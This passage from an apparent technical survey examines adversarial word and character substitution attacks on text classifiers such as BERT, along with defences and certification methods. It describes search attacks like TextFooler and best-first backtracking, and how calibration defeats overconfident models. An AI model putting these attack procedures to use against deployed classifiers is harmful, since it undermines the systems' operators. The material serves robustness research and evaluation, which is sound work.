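| Ordinary | 82.4 / 54.8 / 42.4 | 77.0 / 51.0 / 24.4 |
| Random augmentation | 81.0 / 56.1 / 46.2 | 74.5 / 57.0 / 33.8 |
| HotFlip augmentation | 81.2 / 69.0 / 51.0 | 76.1 / 70.4 / 33.4 |
| A3T with HotFlip | 78.8 / 68.1 / 55.1 | 72.4 / 66.3 / 44.7 |
| A3T with full search | 77.7 / 69.8 / 59.8 | 71.6 / 65.0 / 55.2 |

With HotFlip augmentation, the word model's attack accuracy was 18 points above its exhaustive accuracy. The gap was 6.1 points when the attacker could only delete stop words and swap in synonyms, and 12.7 points when the attacker could only repeat words and swap in synonyms. Large gaps can occur in word-level attacks too, but in these experiments they appeared when the attacker could do more than swap in synonyms.

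Attack accuracy was also a poor guide to which method was better. In the word experiment, HotFlip augmentation and both versions of A3T scored within 1.7 points of each other under attack, but their exhaustive accuracies ranged from 51.0% to 59.8%. In the character experiment, HotFlip augmentation scored 13.4 points higher than random augmentation under attack, yet the two were almost equally robust.

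Some of A3T's advantage comes from better search and not from the bounds. In the word experiment, A3T with HotFlip beat HotFlip augmentation by 4.1 points of exhaustive accuracy, and trying every text in the search set added another 4.7. Combining search with bounds does not always help. When the attacker could delete one character and replace another, A3T with HotFlip reached 32.9% exhaustive accuracy, while HotFlip augmentation alone reached 38.0%. A3T with full search reached 44.8%, but full search is only practical when the transformations in the search set produce few texts.

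Training on bounds alone can also lower clean accuracy. Swapping two adjacent characters preserves length, so Zhang and colleagues could train one network this way against an attacker who swaps and replaces characters. Its clean accuracy on SST-2 was 58.8%, compared with 77.0% after ordinary training. They attribute the drop to the bounded region being much larger than the set of real perturbations. On news articles, however, the same approach reached 86.9% exhaustive accuracy, about the same as A3T.

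To test a larger space than the one used in training, Zhang and colleagues took word-level models trained for up to two stop-word deletions and two synonym replacements. They then raised the maximum number of synonym replacements in the test from one to four. Exhaustive accuracy fell by 1.4 points for A3T with full search and by at least 4.2 points for ordinary training and both kinds of augmentation. It was still possible to enumerate every variant in this experiment, but this soon becomes impossible for character changes. A 300-character text has more than 20 billion variants if the attacker may delete four characters and replace one.

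A3T requires an affine first layer, which rules out LSTMs. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (2021), a later paper by the same three researchers, presents a separate method for those networks. The method can certify perturbation spaces too large to enumerate.

### The same network under a tighter proof

Low certified accuracy often results from the method used to compute the bounds. Huang and colleagues found that IBP could not verify most examples for networks not trained for it, even though enumeration showed that their ordinary synonym model was robust on 69.8% of sentences.

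Tighter bounds explain only part of the gain of up to 33.2 points that Huang and colleagues got from counter-fitted vectors. They had to train new networks on those vectors, and the new networks also had higher exhaustive accuracy. To separate loose bounds from a fragile network, one has to keep the network fixed and change only the proof.

*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) contains such a comparison. Xu, Shi and colleagues certify transformers, the kind of network BERT is. They build on *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), which introduced the first method for doing this and obtained much tighter bounds than IBP.

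Where IBP keeps an interval, Xu and colleagues keep two linear functions of the input $x$, one below the network's output and one above it:

$$\underline{W}x + \underline{b} \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; \overline{W}x + \overline{b}$$

These functions record how values depend on the input, so equal terms can cancel, which is not possible under IBP. At activations and other non-linear operations, the method still has to replace the exact function with one line above it and one below, which loses some precision.

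The linear lower bound also makes it possible to minimise over actual words instead of a box. Let $c_i(w)$ be the amount that word $w$ contributes to the bound at position $i$, and let $g_{i,j}$ be the lowest total after the first $i$ positions with $j$ replacements. Xu and colleagues compute

$$g_{i,j} = \min\Big(g_{i-1,j} + c_i(x_i), \;\; g_{i-1,j-1} + \min_{w \ne x_i} c_i(w)\Big)$$

starting from $g_{0,0} = \underline{b}$, where $w$ ranges over the synonym set. The first option keeps the original word and the second replaces it. The lowest $g_{L,j}$ with $j \le \delta$ is a lower bound for all texts with at most $\delta$ changes, where $L$ is the number of words. The program only has to fill in a small table, however many texts there are.

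For the score $a + b - 0.55$, "good" contributes 0.6, "fine" 0.5, "film" 0.1 and "movie" 0.2. The lowest total is $0.5 + 0.1 - 0.55 = 0.05$, so this method certifies the model, which IBP could not do. For the score $a - b - 0.05$, the same calculation gives $-0.05$ if both words may change, and a real text, "fine movie", has that score. If only one word may change, the bound is 0.05 and the method certifies this model too.

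Xu and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on SST-2 without any defence, and its clean accuracy was 82.0%. They then computed its certified accuracy with three kinds of bounds, using Jia and colleagues' method to build the synonym sets. "Forward" carries linear bounds from the input to the output. "Forward and backward" uses those bounds for the inner layers, then works back from the output to get a tighter final bound.

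| Bounds | 1 change | 2 changes | 3 changes | 6 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Forward | 60.6 | 47.1 | 40.5 | 35.0 |
| Forward and backward | 65.0 | 51.2 | 44.5 | 38.7 |

The network is the same in every row. With up to six changes, it is robust on at least 38.7% of the test sentences, but IBP certified only 0.6%. Someone who saw only the IBP result might have concluded that the network was not robust at all.

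Part of the difference arises because IBP does not apply the cap here, so its bounds have to cover more texts than the linear bounds do. This matters most in the column for one change. But certified accuracy with the tightest bounds barely fell between five changes (39.2%) and six (38.7%), so removing the cap would probably not have lowered it much further. Most of the improvement at six changes therefore seems to come from tighter bounds.

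This makes the augmented IMDB model's certified accuracy of 0.3% very weak evidence of fragility, because IBP gives figures near zero for ordinary networks whether or not they are quite robust. Jia and colleagues' ordinary CNN, which the genetic attack fooled on almost every review, had a certified accuracy of 0.1%, close to the transformer's 0.6%. The best evidence about the augmented CNN is still its attack accuracy, which shows that it is robust on at most 35.2% of the reviews.

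Linear bounds do not always help. For an ordinarily trained LSTM on the same task, Xu and colleagues certified 0.6% with IBP and nothing with linear bounds. Jia and colleagues suggest that long chains of computation in such networks amplify any looseness, but the LSTM itself could also be fragile, and we can't tell from these results which explanation is right.

A tighter proof method raises certified accuracy much less after certifiably robust training, because training has already narrowed the network's IBP intervals. With up to six changes, the transformer averaged 76.6% certified accuracy when both training and proof used IBP, and 77.4% with a combination of IBP and linear bounds.

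In image classification, certified accuracy can depend heavily on the proof method. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) examined CNNs trained against attacks but not for any particular proof method. For one such network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, linear-programming bounds verified 1% of the test images, while the paper's semidefinite-programming method verified 88%. On CIFAR-10, the figure rose from 6% to 40%.

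The method describes each ReLU by quadratic conditions instead of linear approximations. If $v$ is the input of a ReLU and $z$ is its output, the conditions are

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge v, \qquad z(z - v) \le 0$$

Neither $z$ nor $z - v$ can be negative, so their product can be at most zero only if one of them is zero. So $z$ must equal the larger of $v$ and 0. The program then gives each condition a weight and adds the weighted conditions to the quantity it bounds. Any non-negative weights give a valid bound, so the program can keep adjusting them to tighten the bound and stop at any time. Earlier solvers for this kind of problem needed memory that grew with the fourth power of the number of neurons, while the memory needed by Dathathri and colleagues' version grows only linearly.

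For synonyms, a more precise treatment of the layers would solve only part of the problem. In the example with the score $a + b - 0.55$, IBP's lower bound of $-0.05$ is already exact for the boxes, because some point inside them has that score. Any proof that starts from the same boxes must cover that point, however precisely it handles the network. Xu and colleagues' calculation succeeds because it minimises over the actual words.

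## How much of the measured robustness survives a stronger attack?

A tighter proof can raise the lower bound on a model's robust accuracy, and a stronger attack can lower the upper bound by an amount that depends on the defence. When Ivgi and Berant trained BERT on IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered before training, about two thirds of the gain against TextFooler disappeared under a better search. When they attacked the model throughout training instead, the gain remained. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes a worse case, in which accuracy under attack tripled although none of the model's predictions had changed.

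### A search that can go back

TextFooler never reverses a replacement. Ivgi and Berant's own attack, best-first search over a factorised graph (BFF), can return to an earlier text and try something else. It keeps the texts it has tested in a priority queue, a list from which the entry with the lowest score always comes out first. The score is the probability that the model gives the correct label. The attack works as follows:

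1. Put the original text in the queue.
2. Take out the entry with the lowest score. If the model misclassifies it, stop.
3. If the entry is a text, make a probe for every position that may still change, by inserting a random synonym there. If the entry is a probe, make one text for each synonym at the probed position.
4. Query the model on the new entries, add them to the queue with their scores, and return to step 2 until the search budget runs out.

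BFF keeps the entries it passes over in the queue. In the earlier example, greedy search missed the errors reachable only from the runner-up, but BFF returns to the runner-up once the first choice fails to lead to an error.

Probing the positions first saves queries. For an average IMDB review, testing every single replacement takes about 350 queries per step, so a budget of 2,000 would run out during the sixth step, although the attacker is allowed to change 25 words. Probing the 97 replaceable positions and then testing the synonyms at the best one takes about 101 queries per step, so the same budget would last almost 20 steps.

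TextFooler uses even fewer queries, but it can't make use of a large query budget. It ranks the words once and goes through them in that order. On a review of average length, it runs out of substitutions to try after at most about 600 queries.

Ivgi and Berant measured attack success rates at different query budgets on IMDB and on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The average BoolQ paragraph has 39 replaceable words and roughly $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ variants, far fewer than the average IMDB review. TextFooler did well at first and then levelled off, while BFF was ahead after a few hundred queries. Without backtracking, BFF found fewer errors, especially on BoolQ. A greedy search without probes did badly because it soon used up its queries.

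### Which gains held up

The table gives attack accuracy on IMDB, in per cent, for BERT models trained in six ways. Every attack searched the same perturbation space and could make up to 2,000 queries per review. The random attack only tries random variants.

| Training | Random | TextFooler | Genetic | BFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.1 | 70.2 | 54.1 | 49.9 |
| Offline, TextFooler | 67.7 | 77.5 | 56.7 | 52.5 |
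| Offline, BFF | 75.4 | 76.9 | 64.1 | 58.6 |
| Online, random search | 87.0 | 76.4 | 79.6 | 68.5 |
| Online, TextFooler | 81.1 | 84.2 | 73.7 | 69.7 |
| Online, BFF | 87.0 | 84.9 | 81.9 | 79.0 |

Offline training with TextFooler raised accuracy by 7.3 points against TextFooler but by only 2.6 points against BFF. Against random variants, the trained model did worse than the ordinary one. Drawing 2,000 random variants also exposed more errors in the trained model than TextFooler did (67.7% accuracy against 77.5%), so the errors that TextFooler missed were not especially rare.

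Online training with BFF gave the best or joint best result in every column. The model kept 81.9% accuracy against the genetic attack, which was not used in training, so it had not just adapted to one search algorithm. TextFooler understated the gain over ordinary training, which was 14.7 points under that attack and 29.1 points under BFF. A weak attack also misses errors in the undefended model, and so overstates that model's robustness.

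A weak attack can also hide the difference between two defences. The model trained online with random search and the one trained online with BFF both scored 87.0% against random variants, but their scores differed by 10.5 points against BFF.

In their main comparison, Ivgi and Berant attacked each text with both BFF and TextFooler, and counted it as correctly classified only if both attacks failed. The table gives these accuracies in per cent, and training time on IMDB as a multiple of ordinary training time. FreeLB is one of the methods that shift word vectors instead of replacing words.

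| Training | SST-2 | BoolQ | IMDB | Time, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.5 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 1 |
| FreeLB | 82.1 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 1.8 |
| 4 random copies | 83.6 | 58.4 | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| 12 random copies | 84.2 | 63.0 | 60.1 | 11.5 |
| Offline, TextFooler | 83.5 | 61.5 | 49.0 | 56.1 |
| Offline, BFF | 84.6 | 62.3 | 54.3 | 60.0 |
| Online, TextFooler | 84.0 | 65.3 | 67.4 | 58.0 |
| Online, random search | 84.9 | 66.0 | 68.5 | 249.3 |
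| Online, BFF | 85.3 | 68.7 | 78.9 | 270.7 |

Offline augmentation with an attack was an inefficient use of time on IMDB. Twelve random copies of each review gave a higher score than offline BFF in about a fifth of the time. FreeLB did slightly better than the random copies and took less than twice as long as ordinary training, although it was the weakest defence on the other two datasets. Online BFF scored much higher than the others on IMDB but made training about 270 times slower. Online TextFooler achieved about 70% of online BFF's improvement in roughly a fifth of the time.

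None of these methods lowered clean accuracy on IMDB, which stayed between 93.4% and 94.2%. Certifiably robust training lowered it by eight points for Jia and colleagues' CNN. No proof guarantees BERT's advantage, however, so 78.9% is an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

The gains on SST-2 are smaller but easier to trust. BFF eventually tries every permitted text if it has enough queries, and 2,000 are nearly enough for most SST-2 sentences because they have so few variants. The 4.8-point gain from online BFF on SST-2 is therefore probably a real gain in robust accuracy. On IMDB, where 2,000 queries cover almost none of the permitted texts, a better search might lower all the figures again.

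A stronger search might find more bad synonyms, so some of its successes would not be real errors. To check this, Ivgi and Berant asked 25 graduate students to label original texts, random variants and variants that BFF had found. On IMDB, the students were right about 98% of the originals and 96% of BFF's variants. The drop was larger on BoolQ, from 89.0% to 83.5%. Bad substitutions could explain a few points of BFF's success on BoolQ, but very little of the fall from 93.4% to 41.2% on IMDB.

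### When the scores stop guiding the attack

All these attacks except random guessing use changes in the model's confidence to choose replacements. A model can disrupt this signal without becoming more robust.

A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, its logit $l_c$, and then turns the logits into probabilities with a softmax. A parameter called the temperature, $T$, can make these probabilities more or less extreme:

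$$P(c \mid x; T) = \frac{e^{l_c / T}}{\sum_i e^{l_i / T}}$$

Dividing all logits by the same positive number never changes which is largest, so every text keeps its label at every temperature.

Suppose the logit for "positive" is 4 higher than the logit for "negative", which gives a confidence of 98.2%. One synonym reduces this lead to 3.8 and the confidence to 97.8%. Another reduces them to 3 and 95.3%, so the attack chooses it. At $T = 0.01$, the three leads become 400, 380 and 300. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the confidence to exactly 1 for any lead above about 17, so all three texts receive the same score. The attack then has no basis for choosing the second synonym, even though it still brings the text closer to an error than the first does.

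Gradients don't help the attacker here. For two classes, the derivative of the confidence $p$ with respect to the original lead is $p(1-p)/T$, which is zero once $p$ has rounded to 1. A very high temperature causes a similar problem, because all confidences are close to 50% and differ only in distant decimal places.

Raina and colleagues ran TextFooler against DeBERTa, a pretrained network similar to BERT, on Rotten Tomatoes, a collection of short film reviews. The ordinarily trained model had 17.8% accuracy under this attack, and lowering the temperature at test time raised it to 54.4%. Every altered review that fooled the original model would still have fooled the rescaled one, so the entire gain came from the attack failing to find those reviews.

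### What was left after calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. An attacker can restore the lost signal by recalibrating the model:

1. Collect the model's logits $l$ on a set of labelled texts.
2. Choose the temperature that makes the correct labels most probable, $T_a = \arg\min_T \sum_i -\log P(y_i \mid x_i; T)$.
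3. Attack a copy of the model whose logits are divided by $T_a$.
4. Submit the altered texts to the original model.

Raina and colleagues also tried a more direct method. They ran DeepWordBug, an attack that introduces typing errors, on held-out texts at different temperatures and searched for the temperature that gave the lowest accuracy.

The table shows how much calibration reduced the apparent robustness. PGD shifts word vectors by gradient steps during training, much like FreeLB. DDi-AT does the same with several shifted versions of each text and combines their gradients into one network update. The models in all rows except the first two were trained with gradient normalisation, which turned out to cause the overconfidence.

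| Model | TextFooler | Calibrated | PWWS | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8 | – | 20.4 | – |
| Ordinary, low temperature | 54.4 | 17.8 | 59.3 | 20.5 |
| Gradient normalisation only | 47.2 | 18.8 | 53.0 | 21.4 |
| DDi-AT | 56.5 | 18.4 | 61.1 | 23.1 |
| PGD | 58.0 | 17.7 | 64.5 | 25.2 |
| ASCC | 54.3 | 15.1 | 64.0 | 23.5 |

Under TextFooler, no method kept more than a point of its advantage over ordinary training. Under PWWS, PGD kept 4.8 points of an apparent 44-point gain. Searching directly for a temperature gave similar results for the overconfident models, but it made more difference for a model that Raina and colleagues had made extremely underconfident. Under DeepWordBug, that model scored 31.5% after ordinary calibration and 22.0% after the direct search, close to the unmodified model's 20.1%.

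Gradient normalisation rescales every training update to the same length, while the more common gradient clipping shortens only updates that exceed a limit. When Raina and colleagues trained DDi-AT with normalisation, its average confidence on texts altered by PWWS was 99.9%, compared with about 86% with clipping or with neither. A likely explanation is that gradients normally shrink as a model fits its training data, so the logits stop growing. Normalised updates don't shrink, so the logits can keep growing long after the model predicts the labels correctly.

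Data augmentation was not the main cause of the false robustness. Raina and colleagues also trained a model on texts that DeepWordBug had altered, without gradient normalisation. Its accuracy rose from 20.1% to 37.4% against DeepWordBug and from 17.8% to 22.4% against TextFooler. Both gains are much smaller than those of the overconfident models. The gain was larger against the attack used to alter the training texts, which looks like the familiar weakness of offline augmentation. The paper's table of calibrated results gives the same figures for this model, down to the standard deviations, so they may come from the earlier table instead of a new test. The calibrated figures for ASCC likewise match those for ASCC trained without normalisation.

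Calibration requires logits or precise probabilities. If a service reports only "positive, 100%", an attacker can't recover the differences that rounding has removed. They can still use a label-only attack such as Guo and colleagues' LBA, which temperature doesn't affect because it leaves every label the same. Temperature doesn't affect certified accuracy either, because the proof shows that the correct class keeps the highest logit, and dividing all logits by $T$ doesn't change which one is highest.

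### Raising the temperature during training

Raina and colleagues also used temperature as a defence. Dividing the logits by a large number during training pulls the class probabilities together, so the logits have to be further apart to fit the labels. They expected this to move texts further from the decision boundary. At $T = 200$, accuracy after calibration rose from 18.8% to 26.8% under TextFooler and from 21.4% to 31.5% under PWWS, while clean accuracy fell by one point. Very high temperatures made the models worse, probably because the smoothed probabilities gave them too little to learn from.

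Wang and Lin report far larger gains from the same idea in their 2025 benchmark of seven existing defences and a new variant. With $T = 10$, DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler on the same film reviews rose from 9.9% to 47.8%, a gain of 38 points compared with the 8 points Raina and colleagues found. BERT's accuracy rose from 3.9% to 35.3%.

Most of these gains may not be real. Wang and Lin describe no calibration at test time. A network trained with its logits divided by ten will tend to have logits about ten times too large once the division is removed, and the same overconfidence raised an ordinary model's score from 17.8% to 54.4%. The temperatures and training runs differ, so the results can't be compared exactly, but calibrating the models would show how much of the gain is real.

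Other results in the benchmark are also reasons for caution. On two sets of multiple-choice commonsense questions, training at $T = 10$ improved accuracy under TextFooler by only about one point. Wang and Lin's variant, TTSO++, sets the temperature to $10 + 0.5\,H(p)$, where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the predicted probabilities. With two classes, the entropy is at most 0.69, so the temperature stays between 10 and 10.35. Such a small adjustment seems unlikely to explain the further 2.8 points that the variant gained with BERT on film reviews. With 1,066 test reviews, chance could produce a difference of that size.

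### Several defences against several attacks

The defence that looks best against one attack may not look best against another. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared eleven defences, including one of their own, against three attacks under the same limits. Each attack could change at most 10% of the words in an IMDB review or 30% in a news article, choose from at most 50 substitutes per word, and query the model at most 50 times for each word in the text. The altered text also had to meet a minimum similarity in meaning to the original.

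The table shows selected results for BERT on IMDB, in per cent. TextBugger mixes typing errors with word replacement, and BERT-Attack takes its replacements from a language model. SAFER repeatedly replaces words with random synonyms and combines the resulting predictions. FreeLB++ is Li and colleagues' modified version of FreeLB.

| Defence | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
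| None | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Adversarial augmentation | 91.9 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| ASCC | 87.8 | 19.4 | 14.1 | 11.0 |
| DNE | 90.4 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 27.0 |
| FreeLB | 93.0 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| SAFER | 91.5 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| FreeLB++ | 93.2 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |

Augmentation added 8.7 points against TextFooler and 10.8 against TextBugger, but only 1.6 against BERT-Attack. Some of this difference could come from the replacement words rather than the search, because BERT-Attack uses words that the other attacks don't.

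The result for ASCC is far below the 70.2% that Dong and colleagues reported for BERT under the genetic attack. Li and colleagues gave the defenders a different synonym list from the attackers, which put methods that prepare for one list at a disadvantage. The attacks and limits also differed, so we can't judge from the drop how good the original search was.

FreeLB++ leads because it searches a larger region during training. The original FreeLB keeps the shifted word vectors within a small distance of the real ones. Li and colleagues removed this limit and took more gradient steps. On news articles, accuracy under TextFooler was 30.5% with the tightest limit they tried and 45.8% with no limit. Too many steps made the model worse, possibly because the shifted vectors no longer resembled real text.

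Even FreeLB++ was not always the best defence. On news articles, it scored 51.5% under TextFooler, compared with 37.9% for RanMASK, which hides random words and combines many predictions. Under BERT-Attack, RanMASK did better, scoring 49.5% compared with 41.8% for FreeLB++.

All three attacks in this benchmark are greedy. Li and colleagues left out genetic attacks because they were slow and did poorly within the query limit. The limit was about 10,400 queries for an average IMDB review, but the three attacks averaged fewer than 500 against the undefended model and at most about 1,100 against FreeLB++. The scores therefore don't show what a search with backtracking could have done with the remaining queries.

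The way SAFER combines its predictions made a larger difference than most of the defences. Under TextFooler on news articles, it scored 31.8% with averaged logits and 78.6% with a majority vote, while clean accuracy was 94.3% in both cases. If SAFER predicts the same class for all 100 random copies of an article, a slightly harmful synonym usually changes none of the votes, so the attack detects no effect and skips that word. Li and colleagues attribute the higher score to this and recommend averaged logits when testing new defences. Part of the gain might be genuine, unlike the gain from changing the temperature, because averaging and voting can label some texts differently.

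*Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) tests detectors of machine-written text against 16 kinds of manipulation, including Yoo and Qi's word-replacement attack. This attack succeeded 45.5% of the time against a detector with no special defence. Training on paraphrases increased the rate to 50.1%, while training on edited texts reduced it to 37.5%. The paper's own adversarially trained detector had the lowest rate, 5.1%.

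The rate was also low for RanMASK, at 11.2%, and for three related methods, at 6.2% to 14.5%. These methods normally classify by majority vote. If the detectors in this test did too, the attack may have lost its signal in the same way as against SAFER.

### What a credible test needs

A test should count a text as correctly classified only if every attack fails on it. Even the lowest score from a single attack can overstate robustness, because different attacks find errors in different texts. For ordinarily trained BERT on IMDB, Ivgi and Berant measured 49.9% accuracy under BFF alone and 41.2% under BFF and TextFooler together. TextFooler was a much weaker attack, but it apparently found errors that BFF missed in almost 9% of the reviews. For the model trained online with BFF, adding TextFooler lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

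Averaging over attacks hides the effect of the stronger one. Wang and Lin report the average fall in accuracy under TextFooler and TextBugger. On SciTail, a set of science questions, undefended BERT lost 52.1% of its accuracy under one attack and 65.3% under the other, an average of 58.7%. An attacker who can try both would reduce its accuracy by at least 65.3%.

Results should also include a curve of attack accuracy against search budget. When Ivgi and Berant raised the budget beyond 2,000 queries, TextFooler and random search levelled off, but BFF and the genetic attack kept finding new errors, especially on IMDB. A flat curve for TextFooler is therefore weak evidence of robustness, since the attack may have exhausted its search. If a search with backtracking is still finding errors at the end of its budget, the reported accuracy is too high. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same at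 larger budgets, which gives some support to comparisons made at 2,000 queries.

The attacks have to run against the finished model, including any averaging or voting it uses, rather than reuse a fixed set of altered texts. When Raina and colleagues tested the DDi-AT model on texts that had fooled the ordinary model, its accuracy fell, but less than when they attacked a calibrated copy of the DDi-AT model itself.

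Every test that uses confidence scores should include calibration. It adjusts a single number and needs only unmodified texts, so it takes very little computation compared with the attack. Searching directly for a temperature is slower because it repeats an attack many times, but it can be necessary for underconfident models. For a classifier that votes, the tester can search with averaged logits and then submit the resulting texts to the voting version. Random search is also a useful check, because if it finds more errors than a guided attack with the same budget, something is wrong with the guidance.

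Confirming a small difference requires repeated training runs and enough test texts. With 1,000 reviews, an accuracy of 79% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Ivgi and Berant trained each of their attack-based IMDB models only once because training took so long. For the IMDB models they trained three times, the standard deviation was as high as 2.1 points. The 25-point difference between online and offline BFF is far too large to be due to chance, but the one-point difference between online random search and online TextFooler could easily be.

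## Can transformers and large language models be certified?

Transformers and large language models can be certified only in part. Bound propagation has so far produced useful certificates for small transformers. BERT can get a certificate from a vote over many randomly altered copies of the text, but the guarantee covers the vote, not BERT's answer to a single text. For large language models, the existing certificates depend on approximations. Some recent papers report accuracy under attack as "certified" accuracy.

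### Why intervals widen in a transformer

IBP loses precision with every layer. BERT's usual version has 12 layers, each with two operations that make this worse: attention and normalisation.

Self-attention computes three vectors for every word, called its query, key and value. With one row per word in the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d_k$ coordinates per key, the output is

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

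The product of a query and a key scores a pair of words. The softmax turns the scores into weights, and each word's output is a weighted average of all the values. Synonyms can change both factors of each product at once.

Suppose queries and keys have 64 coordinates, each in $[-1, 1]$. IBP then places the dot product in $[-64, 64]$ and the score in $[-8, 8]$. In a two-word text, the weight of either word could be anything from about $10^{-7}$ to almost 1, so the bounds give practically no information about which word counts. The averaging step adds more slack. If a value coordinate lies in $[0, 1]$ for all words of a 200-word review, so does any weighted average of it. But IBP ignores that the weights add up to one and gives every weight its maximum at the same time, which puts the upper bound near 200.

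Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a word's coordinates from each coordinate and divides the result by their standard deviation. Suppose a vector has two coordinates, the first in $[1, 2]$ and the second in $[0, 0.9]$. The standard deviation and the first coordinate's distance from the mean both equal half the difference between the coordinates, which lies in $[0.05, 1]$. The normalised first coordinate is therefore always 1, but dividing the interval for the distance by the interval for the standard deviation gives $[0.05, 20]$.

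Also, because attention makes each word's output depend on every other word, one wide interval in the input can widen the intervals at all positions in the next layer.

### Tighter bounds for attention

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* addresses the products by bounding them with planes instead of fixed numbers. For $x$ in $[l_x, u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y, u_y]$, neither $x - l_x$ nor $y - l_y$ can be negative, so their product can't be negative either. Multiplying out $(x - l_x)(y - l_y) \ge 0$ gives a lower bound on $xy$, and $(x - l_x)(u_y - y) \ge 0$ gives an upper bound:

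$$l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y \;\le\; xy \;\le\; u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y$$

Both bounds are linear in $x$ and $y$, so terms can still cancel in later layers. Tracing the bounds back through attention requires tracking how every position depends on every other. The method avoids this by computing the bounds for attention in a forward pass, which reduces the amount of backward computation by a factor proportional to the length of the text.

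The same argument with $u_x - x$ in place of $x - l_x$ gives a second pair of planes. For $x$ and $y$ in $[0, 1]$, the two lower bounds on $xy$ are $0$ and $x + y - 1$. The first is exact when both values are 0, and the second when both are 1. The larger of the two is at least as tight as either, but it isn't a plane, and carrying both through the network would make the number of bounds grow exponentially.

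Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, get around this by writing the larger of two quantities $A$ and $B$ as $A + \text{ReLU}(B - A)$, since there are well-developed methods for bounding a ReLU with linear functions. One version of their method chooses a plane by a fixed rule, and the other adjusts the bounds step by step, stopping once they are tight enough for a certificate. On ten transformers, including a compressed BERT called TinyBERT, the bounds were tighter than those of *Robustness Verification for Transformers* for most of 1,400 verification tasks, though they took longer to compute.

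However, both papers certify a ball around the vectors of selected words rather than a list of synonyms. A ball that reaches a word's most distant synonym extends just as far in every other direction, so it covers many points that no permitted text can produce. Xu and colleagues avoid this by calculating over the actual synonyms, but the certificates described earlier were for a single-layer transformer.

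Exact verification would remove the slack. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) works towards it by looking for the smallest perturbation that changes a transformer's answer, but this is hard to scale because exact verification is NP-hard even for a simple ReLU network. The paper also describes an improvement from earlier work that needs less computation. It adds the constraint that softmax weights sum to one, which rules out the bound of 200 in the example above.

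BERT splits some words into several pieces, which creates another difficulty for methods that draw a box around each word. If a synonym has more pieces than the original word, every later piece shifts position.

### Voting over random substitutions

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, avoid the network's internals entirely. Their method treats the model as a black box, called the base classifier, and works as follows:

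1. For every word in the incoming text, draw a random replacement from that word's substitution set.
2. Record the base classifier's label for the altered text.
3. Repeat this many times and return the most common label.

The result is a smoothed classifier. Let $g(x, c)$ be the probability that a random copy of text $x$ receives label $c$.

For each word $w$, the classifier may draw words from a substitution set $P_w$, which differs from the synonym set that the attacker chooses from. To build $P_w$, Ye and colleagues follow chains of synonyms from $w$ to collect a group of connected words. If the group has fewer than $K = 100$ words, $P_w$ is the whole group. Otherwise, it contains the 100 words in the group closest to $w$.

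An attacker who replaces "film" with "movie" makes the classifier draw from the substitution set of "movie" instead. If the two sets have the same size and share 95% of their words, one can pair up the random draws so that they agree 95% of the time. For a whole text, let $q_i$ be the overlap at position $i$ for the attacker's most disruptive choice:

$$q_i = \min_{w \in S(x,i)} \frac{|P_{x_i} \cap P_w|}{|P_{x_i}|}, \qquad D(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{L} q_i$$

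The draws at different positions are independent, so the whole random text stays the same with probability at least $\prod_i q_i$. Even if the base classifier changes its label on all the remaining draws, no vote share can change by more than $D(x)$. If the attacker can change at most $R$ words, the product includes only the $R$ smallest overlaps.

An attack can lower the correct label's share by $D(x)$ and raise a rival's share by the same amount. The smoothed classifier is therefore certainly robust at $x$ if

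$$g(x, y) - \max_{c \ne y} g(x, c) - 2D(x) > 0$$

Ye and colleagues prove that nobody can improve this bound without knowing more about the base classifier than its vote shares on the original text.

Those shares also have to be estimated. With $n$ random copies and $|Y|$ classes, the estimated margin exceeds the true one by no more than

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta) + \ln |Y|}{2n}}$$

with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$. Ye and colleagues use 5,000 copies and $\delta = 0.01$, which gives an allowance of 0.046 for two classes. A certificate requires a margin larger than this allowance. For a review at which the classifier isn't certifiably robust, the chance of a false certificate is then at most 1%.

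Suppose a positive review has six words with an overlap of 95% and complete overlap everywhere else. Then $D = 1 - 0.95^6 = 0.265$. If the base classifier labels 4,100 of the 5,000 copies positive, the estimated margin is $0.82 - 0.18 - 2 \times 0.265 = 0.110$. This exceeds the allowance of 0.046, so the review gets a certificate. With seven such words, the margin falls to 0.037 and the certificate fails. Drawing 20,000 copies would halve the allowance to 0.023, which would be enough if the vote shares stayed the same. With eight words, the margin is negative, so drawing more copies can't help.

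### Where the overlap comes from

If each of the 97 replaceable words in an average IMDB review had an overlap of 99%, $D$ would be 0.62, and even a unanimous vote would fail the test. A long review in which every word may change can therefore be certified only if almost all the overlaps are 100%.

Small groups provide this. If a group has fewer than 100 words, all its members have the same substitution set, so replacing one with another has no effect on the random draws. Only words in larger groups can have incomplete overlaps. The choice of $K$ therefore matters a great deal, as Ye and colleagues' results for a CNN on IMDB show, in per cent:

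| $K$ | 20 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
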